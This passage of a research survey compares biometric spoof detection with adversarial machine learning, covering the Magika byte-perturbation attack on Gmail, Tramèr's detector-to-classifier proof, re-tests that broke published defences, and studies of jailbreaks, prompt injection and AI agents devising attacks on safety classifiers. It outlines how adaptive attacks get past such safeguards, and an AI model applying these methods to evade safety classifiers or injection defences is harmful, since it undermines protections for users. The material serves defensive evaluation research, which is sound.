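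elShehaby and Matrawy defend the sceptical view for systems that detect intrusions into a computer network. An outsider usually can't see such a system's output, so he can't use it to guide a search. That leaves attacks computed on a substitute model as the most practical kind, and in their experiments regular retraining reduced the effect of gradient attacks even without adversarial examples in the training data. Biometric logins are more exposed, because they give an answer every time and a thief can buy the same phone to practise on. In a companion paper, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, still test with gradients and full access, arguing that a defence that holds under such generous assumptions should do better under realistic ones.

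### Transfer attacks on Gmail's malware scanner

Nasr and colleagues looked for a real system where computing a gradient would be the easier way to attack, and found one in Gmail. Gmail scans attachments for known malware, then uses a neural network called Magika to identify each file's type and send it to a specialised scanner. Disguising malware from the right scanner is laborious, but if Magika mistakes a PDF for another file type, the file goes to a scanner meant for that type.

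The public copy of Magika, Google's file-type classifier, had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so the researchers could mount a white-box attack on a production system. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers used the model's gradient to find the most influential bytes and changed only those they could alter without breaking the file, such as bytes in comments and unused fields. Changing at most 13 bytes per file made Magika misidentify 90% of the files across seven common formats.

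With Google's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect and removed its file extension, because Gmail also routes files by extension. This demonstration used one file, so it does not show how often the complete attack would succeed.

Keeping the production model private made the attack harder but did not prevent it. The researchers trained a substitute on similar data from a different random starting point, and ten-byte changes computed on the substitute fooled the target 35% of the time. When they trained many substitutes and searched for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate approached that of a direct attack. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when they trained against ten-byte changes, and to below 90% with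 fifteen-byte changes.

Their own defence scrambles the bytes with one round of AES encryption, using a secret key, before the network processes them. Even an attacker with 512 substitute models then needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google put this defence into Gmail. The researchers acknowledge that someone with the key, or with enough queries to the real system, could still defeat it.

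Much of this depends on conditions that don't hold for face login. An email attachment reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it, but a printed attack must still work after the camera photographs it. The attacker can also change spare bytes without breaking the malware, whereas a pattern added to a face may stop it from matching the enrolled user. The AES defence may not carry over either. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it works because file types differ so much, and skin and a good print differ far less.

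However, publishing a model creates a similar risk in both fields. A company that builds its product on a public spoof detector gives attackers a good substitute model for developing attacks, even if it retrains the detector. The routing problem also has a counterpart in biometrics. Some products use an ordinary camera by day and an infrared one at night, so an attacker may be able to choose the weaker check by changing the light. If a product changes how it combines several biometrics depending on its surroundings, FIDO requires the laboratory to test each method.

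### Why records of attacks undercount

The attempts that ID.me reported from 2020 mostly used ordinary spoofing methods, which fits the view that fraudsters choose simple ones. The attacks on Windows Hello described earlier were also simple, although security researchers carried them out. SySS, like Hu and colleagues, presented infrared pictures to the camera, while CyberArk injected them. None of these teams searched for a pattern that would fool the login's own model. Researchers also carried out the optimised attacks on commercial products, such as DepthFake's white patches and Yang and colleagues' raised masks.

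Counts like ID.me's include only detected attacks. An impostor who gets through appears in the log as a genuine customer until the victim complains, and the complaint may mention only a missing payment or an unknown loan. The bank then has to work out whether the thief fooled the camera, injected a video or stole a password, and it has little reason to publish the answer. Companies that sell fraud detection, however, have a commercial reason to publish large totals.

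Optimised attacks would be especially easy to miss because they are designed to evade the detector used to count attacks. In a hypothetical example, a service faces 10,000 attacks, 100 of them using optimised artefacts. Its detector catches 95% of the ordinary attacks and 20% of the optimised ones, so optimised attacks make up 1% of all attacks but only about 0.2% of those detected.

| | Ordinary | Optimised | Optimised share |
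|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Caught and recorded | 9,405 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Successful | 495 | 80 | 14% |

From its records, the operator would estimate that one attack in 500 was optimised, although such attacks accounted for one success in seven. A log of blocked attempts is therefore poor evidence that fraudsters don't use optimised artefacts, though this example is not evidence that they do.

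Analysts might not recognise even the 20 recorded cases, because someone who saw a face on paper would probably file it as a print attack, whatever pattern was on it. To check for a computed pattern, the operator would have to keep the image, which raises privacy problems, and run it through the detector again after small shifts and changes in brightness. If the verdict flipped from live to spoof after a barely visible change, the analyst would have reason to suspect a computed pattern. But the detector could still judge the image live after these changes if the pattern had been averaged over simulated recaptures, like the one Zhang and colleagues made.

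## Mathematical results, re-tested defences and lessons for AI robustness

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting small adversarial perturbations and classifying the perturbed images correctly are almost equally hard if computing time is unlimited. Researchers have proposed many detectors for image classifiers because noticing that a picture has been tampered with seems easier than working out what it showed before. One simple method is to shift a suspicious image slightly and run it through the model again.

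### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr defines robustness for image classifiers that may also reject a picture. Such a classifier is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a classifier that rejects everything is not robust.

From any such detector he constructs a classifier that always gives a label. It handles an incoming picture z, which an attacker may have altered, in three steps:

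1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all the pictures within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get z. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct, because z lies within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may come across a different picture x′ first, but

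d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

where d is the distance. The detector labels every picture that it accepts within ε of x correctly, so the label of x′ is correct too. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 wherever the detector was robust at ε.

An invented example with a single pixel shows why the distance halves. The genuine picture has a brightness of 50, and ε is 10. The detector accepts values from 48 to 52 with the correct label, rejects all other values from 40 to 60, and accepts 61 and above with a wrong label. If the attacker moves the pixel to 55, the detector rejects it and the classifier searches the values within 5 of it, from 50 to 60. The only accepted values there are 50 to 52, so the classifier returns the correct label. If the attacker moves the pixel to 57, the detector also rejects it, but the classifier searches from 52 to 62 and may return the wrong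 label it finds at 61.

This classifier is impractical because the search in step 2 is intractable with tens of thousands of pixel values and a neural network as the detector. Tramèr uses it to check other people's claims about their detectors. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures, adversarial training can already produce a classifier that withstands attacks on all its training pictures, but not on new ones. If a detector's claimed results imply a classifier far better than any known one, the detector is therefore either an unannounced breakthrough or, more probably, weaker than its developers think.

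Tramèr compared 14 published detectors with the best classifiers at half the distance, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best available. One team claimed, in effect, that its detector handled 75% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at a certain distance, while the best classifier handled 30% correctly at half that distance. Another team allowed changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest different digit, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another. Most of the 12 teams had tested their detectors only against a fixed set of attacks.

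The argument does not prove that any particular detector fails, because Tramèr cannot rule out that unlimited computing power would help. But defences with mathematical guarantees partly support his reading. The best guaranteed classifier he cites handles 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures at one distance, and the best guaranteed detector handles 37% at twice that distance.

### What the proof leaves out for biometrics

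Tramèr's proof assumes that every image close to x has the same correct label as x. This is reasonable for a picture of a cat, which still shows a cat after a few faint changes. The assumption can fail for liveness, which depends on where a sample came from. Two nearly identical images can have different correct labels if one shows the customer and the other shows a very good print of her.

When applied to a complete login, the definition does not require the system to reject a spoof. Suppose the labels are the enrolled people and a rejection means that the spoof detector has stopped the attempt. If the camera's image of a print lies within ε of a genuine image of the customer, the definition allows the system either to reject the print or to label it as the customer, so unlocking the phone for the print counts as a correct answer. A recogniser with no spoof detector could therefore meet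 the definition.

An artefact is also not limited to a small distance. The attacker can hold up a mask or a large screen, and the recorded image may be far from every genuine image of his own face. Computed spectacles change only part of the picture, but they may change that part completely. Tramèr points out that the size of such a patch does not obey the inequality used in his proof. Suppose an image is 100 by 100 pixels and the size of a change is the area of the smallest square that covers it. Altering a 10 by 10 square in the top left corner is a change of size 100, as is altering one in the bottom right corner. The smallest square that covers both is the whole image, so together they make a change of size 10,000, far larger than the sum of the two.

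The result does apply to one part of the biometric problem, namely the perturbed files of genuine faces in UniAttackData. If a login system recognised an unaltered face and rejected every small perturbation of it, Tramèr's construction would turn that system into a recogniser that withstands perturbations of half the size. Before trusting a low error rate on stored files, builders of unified detectors could compare this implied recogniser with the best robust recognisers available, as Tramèr did with the 14 detectors.

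### Re-testing published defences

Several of the 14 detectors had already failed by the time Tramèr examined them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detection methods from seven recent papers, each under up to three assumptions. The attacker either did not know there was a detector, knew the method but did not have the trained detector, or had both.

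One method, which resembled the analyst's check, blurred each picture by averaging small blocks of pixels before classifying it. It undid 80% of a set of weak perturbations when the attacker ignored the blur. But when Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as another layer of the network and computed the perturbation through it, they needed no more distortion than with no defence.

Other methods used a second neural network to recognise perturbed pictures. One of these caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits whose maker did not know about it. To attack both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner added an artificial class, "adversarial", to the classifier's list and gave it the score

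(D(x) + 1) × (largest score of any real class)

where D(x) is positive when the detector flags the picture. With real-class scores above zero, a flagged picture gets its highest score in the artificial class. An attacker who makes a chosen wrong class come out on top has therefore fooled the detector as well. An ordinary gradient search on the combined scores succeeded every time, with roughly a tenth more distortion than the undefended classifier required. On CIFAR-10, the method was useless before anyone tried to evade it, because catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of ordinary pictures.

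The detector that held up best ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the attacks in the first attempt to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then searched for a perturbation that worked on average over several random versions of the network, the same idea as averaging over simulated recaptures, and fooled the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took about five times the usual distortion, but people still could not see it.

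A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted, all of which their developers said could resist white-box attacks. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker. For example, a defence that rounds every pixel to a few levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually changes nothing after rounding. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the model's answer and ignore it when computing the gradient. With this and two related techniques, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences relied on adversarial training. The better of them still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack, and the researchers did not dispute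 its developers' claims.

They also listed signs that an attack has failed for technical reasons and the defence may not be strong. One is that a single gradient step works better than many. Another is that an attack with no limit on distortion fails to reach 100% success. Yu and colleagues' attack on their own spoof detector showed the second sign.

Researchers responded by designing attacks against their own defences before publishing, and by 2020 nearly all did so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences, most of which had passed such tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. Many teams had reused an attack written for an earlier defence without adjusting it to their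 own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks have to be tuned by hand to each defence and cannot be automated.

These re-tests all used digital files, and most used small images, so they provide little evidence of how often a computed print would still work when captured by a camera. They do show that, for several years running, a developer's own failure to break a defence was poor evidence that others would fail.

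### Reactive and proactive arms races

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes attacks on SABRE, a defence that cleans a picture before classifying it. The published results included about 93% accuracy under a distortion large enough to turn any picture plain grey, which is impossible because the classifier would have nothing left to tell the pictures apart. Carlini found an error in the evaluation code, changed one line, and the accuracy fell to zero. The developers revised the defence three times within about a month, and he got past each revision with a similarly small change, in the last case by adding a minus sign because the gradient pointed the wrong way.

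Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, call this kind of contest a reactive arms race. The attacker studies the system and devises an attack, the designer studies the attack and adds a countermeasure, and the cycle starts again. Their example is image spam. In 2006 and 2007, spammers began putting their text inside pictures, where word-based filters could not find it. Companies responded with software that extracted the text from the pictures, and spammers added visual noise to defeat the software. Researchers then trained classifiers on the appearance of the pictures. Image spam declined afterwards, though Roli and colleagues say this may be because it became too expensive to send.

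Before releasing a system, the designer in a proactive arms race models the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, simulates the best attack under those assumptions, measures the damage, and adds a countermeasure if the damage matters. Roli and colleagues found template poisoning in face recognisers this way. Their system stored the average of a client's five most recent accepted images, and the simulated attacker tried to shift that average with as few printed faces as possible. About halfway through the sequence, the attacker already had a high chance of being accepted as the victim, and the system had begun to reject the victim.

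They do not claim that the proactive approach ends the contest between designers and attackers. A designer cannot simulate an attacker she has not imagined, and can at most expect each new attack to take more time and skill. Their framework also excludes attacks on physical equipment such as sensors. The only physical quantity in the template example is the number of fakes shown, and the example leaves out how hard it is to make a print that the camera accepts.

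Much of spoof detection has been reactive by this definition. A competition includes a new fake-finger material, developers add it to their training data, and then someone finds another. The proactive alternative costs more because a skilled person has to attack each system, though AI systems may now be able to do part of that work.

### Attacks that AI systems devise

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI systems can attack defences against adversarial examples. It contains 75 implementations of such defences, 51 from their developers' published research code and 24 from a teaching course that had rewritten known defences to be easy to read. An AI system received the code and 1,000 images, and had to perturb the images within a fixed limit. An attack counted as successful if the defence's accuracy fell below half its normal level, which is a weaker result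 than a complete break.

In this first version of the study, the best system broke 21% of the research defences. It ran 31 of the 51 defences as a single calculation from picture to answer, obtained a gradient for 22, made one useful gradient step against 13, and completed a full attack on 11. No system broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a software library, because the systems kept calling functions that did not exist in it. The published version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reports that a combination of systems broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the teaching ones. Published attacks on some of the defences could have been in the systems' training data, but giving the systems the relevant attack paper did not help much.

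*Claudini* (2026) instead reports using an AI agent to invent attack methods. The researchers gave the agent more than 30 existing attack algorithms for language models, the results of each, and a script for testing new ones, then let it propose and test improvements by itself. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an openly available OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, a job much like a spoof detector's. The best existing algorithm got 19 of 40 harmful queries past it, and the agent's best got 32. Most of the agent's gains came from combining and tuning known methods, and it did much worse without the earlier attacks.

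*Claudini* argues that this sort of automated search should be the minimum test for any new defence. This partly revises the 2020 conclusion, because an agent can now do some of the tuning that Tramèr and colleagues reserved for people. However, the agent in *Claudini* had access to the internals of every model it attacked.

In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to give an answer that its developer wanted it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for the user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences against these attacks. Earlier evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team attacked each defence with the method that seemed most promising, drawing on gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a public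 competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences let through more than 90% of the attacks, and none was robust.

Two of the twelve defences mark or repeat the user's request so that the model does not follow an instruction hidden in other text. Attacks from a standard stored set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks found by a search adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist unfamiliar ones. Nasr and colleagues compare the field unfavourably with research on image classifiers a decade earlier, because developers had gone back to testing against lists of old attacks.

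Later tests of whole models suggest more progress against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three AI models checked each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed tricks for disguising a request hardly worked any more, and most successes came from attacks that revised the request after each refusal.

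### What AI developers can take from spoofing

Spoof detection has a long history of defences that did well in testing and failed in use, and some of its practices would suit AI developers in general. The first is to report the error rate for the most successful type of attack, which the biometric standards make possible by requiring a separate rate for each type of artefact. A pooled average depends mostly on how many easy attacks the test contained, so it would hide the weakness of a language model that refuses almost every stored jailbreak but complies when an attacker keeps rephrasing.

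The worst result is a noisy statistic, though. If a laboratory makes 150 attempts with each of 14 artefact types, and every type has a true success rate of 5%, the highest measured rate will typically be around 8% by chance. Testing more types tends to raise the highest rate further, so a developer who tests more thoroughly may appear to have the weaker product. Reporting the number of attempts and retesting the type that did worst would correct most of this distortion.

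Holding out whole types of attack predicts performance on new attacks better than a random split does, because a random split puts near-copies of each attack on both sides and inflates the score. Chugh and Jain did this with fingerprint spoof materials, and a language-model developer could likewise train on several families of jailbreak and test on another. But a held-out type is still one that somebody already knew about, and it may resemble a type left in, as Dragon Skin resembled silicone. The test therefore estimates the error on new attacks similar to known ones, and an attacker who searches against the finished system is likely to succeed more often than that.

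An added signal helps only if it depends on something the attacker does not already control. A depth camera stopped flat prints because it measured a different physical property. The second networks that Carlini and Wagner attacked received the same pixels as the first, so an attacker could search for one image that fooled both. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both, but the checks stop being independent once the attacker optimises against the pair. A safety classifier that reads the same text as the language model has a similar weakness. Requiring the user's confirmation before the model emails a new address seems closer to adding a depth camera, because the rule does not depend on how the text is worded. Even a separate sensor is no guarantee, since researchers have imitated both the infrared image and the projected dots that depth cameras rely on.

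Some direct evidence from AI supports limiting attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* describes 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another, changing its approach after each reply, while the defending model treats every message as new. The attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first message and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 messages. A fixed chance of about 0.6% to 1.4% per message, with no learning, would produce the same totals, so the increase does not by itself show that the attacker learned. Either way, an operator could prevent most of the successes by ending the conversation after a few suspicious messages, but would have to recognise the messages as suspicious, and the attacker could open new accounts. Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone, so several attackers who share results can get around a limit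 that applies to each of them.

All these measures inconvenience legitimate users. Biometrics again has the better practice, because the field expects APCER to be reported alongside BPCER. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a detector report how many attacks it catches when it flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high. If a hypothetical service received a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, such a detector would stop about 10,000 legitimate requests to catch at most 100 attacks.

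The comparison with biometrics is less exact for a language model. A biometrics laboratory always knows which of its testers are attacking, but a student, a safety officer and a poisoner may ask about a dangerous chemical in identical words. Two developers may therefore report the same false alarm rate but mean different things by it, if they counted different requests as innocent.

### What spoof detection can take from adversarial testing

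Biometric testing is weakest at assessing attackers who know the detector, the area where adversarial machine learning has learned most from its mistakes. Laboratories test products with artefacts chosen in advance, and competitions rank entries on stored files. Both methods assume an attacker who does not know the detector, which is the easiest of Carlini and Wagner's three cases to defend against. The few physical studies that went further found the same pattern as the re-tests. For example, the detector that Cao and colleagues retrained against coloured light still failed most of the time when they repeated their search against it.

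Researchers have already carried out most of the steps of an adaptive test of a spoof detector, but separately. The vendor would give the laboratory the model, and the laboratory would compute a pattern to fool it, averaging over simulated recaptures. The calculation would need to include the recogniser from the start. The laboratory would then make the artefact and present it to the real sensor, along with an unaltered control. It would repeat the calculation whenever the vendor changed the detector. The warning signs from 2018 would help the testers notice when a search had failed for technical reasons.

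Tests of a defence should not rely on gradients alone. For image classifiers, simple algorithms break defences more reliably than any person could by hand, but Nasr and colleagues found that people are still more effective than existing automated attacks on language models. Spoofing probably falls between these cases, because an algorithm is better at finding a faint pattern, while an experienced tester is more likely to think of trying a different lamp or a sheet of glass.

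A certification body could fairly object that adaptive tests are hard to standardise. Two laboratories of different skill would get different results for the same product, and a vendor that failed at the better one would feel cheated. An automated search with a fixed computing budget, like the one in *Claudini*, could supply a common minimum that does not depend on the tester's skill. It would cover only the digital part of the testing, and a product that passed could still fail against an attacker with a larger budget. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, but a bank choosing a product may care a good deal about how long it holds out.

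### Where the comparison breaks down

A spoofer has to get his attack through a sensor, usually has to be there in person, and may have only a few tries before the system asks for a PIN. Someone attacking a language model over the internet often has none of these problems. The text reaches the model exactly as he typed it, he can't be caught on the spot, and he can automate his attempts. One standard gradient method for language models makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, 256,000 in total, to find a single short string. A person at a camera making one attempt every ten seconds without stopping would need about a month to make that many.

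Adversarial researchers therefore have good reason to judge a defence by its worst case, but applying that standard unchanged to a phone would understate how well its owner is protected. A spoof detector that a white-box attacker defeats every time may still stop nearly everyone who steals a phone. Judging a language model's safeguard by how often a single attack succeeds is a more dangerous mistake. A safeguard that lets through one attack in a thousand would be excellent at a border gate, but online an attacker with a thousand tries has about a 63% chance of getting through, if the tries are independent.

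The consequences also differ. A mask of one customer opens only that customer's account, so a thief needs a new mask for each victim. A successful jailbreak may work for anyone who copies the text, until the developer blocks it. But the developer can watch all the traffic and change the model for everyone the same day, while a phone maker has to persuade millions of owners to install an update.

Some biometric systems restrain attackers less than a phone does, since attackers can bypass the sensor remotely by calling a bank's voice login or injecting video into a remote identity check. The lockout may then be the only one of the three protections left, and because it applies per account, an attacker with a list of stolen identities can spread attempts across them. Some attackers of ordinary AI systems face a sensor but no lockout. A sticker meant to make a car misread a road sign has to work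 when seen through the car's camera, but if it fails, the attacker can wait for the next car.
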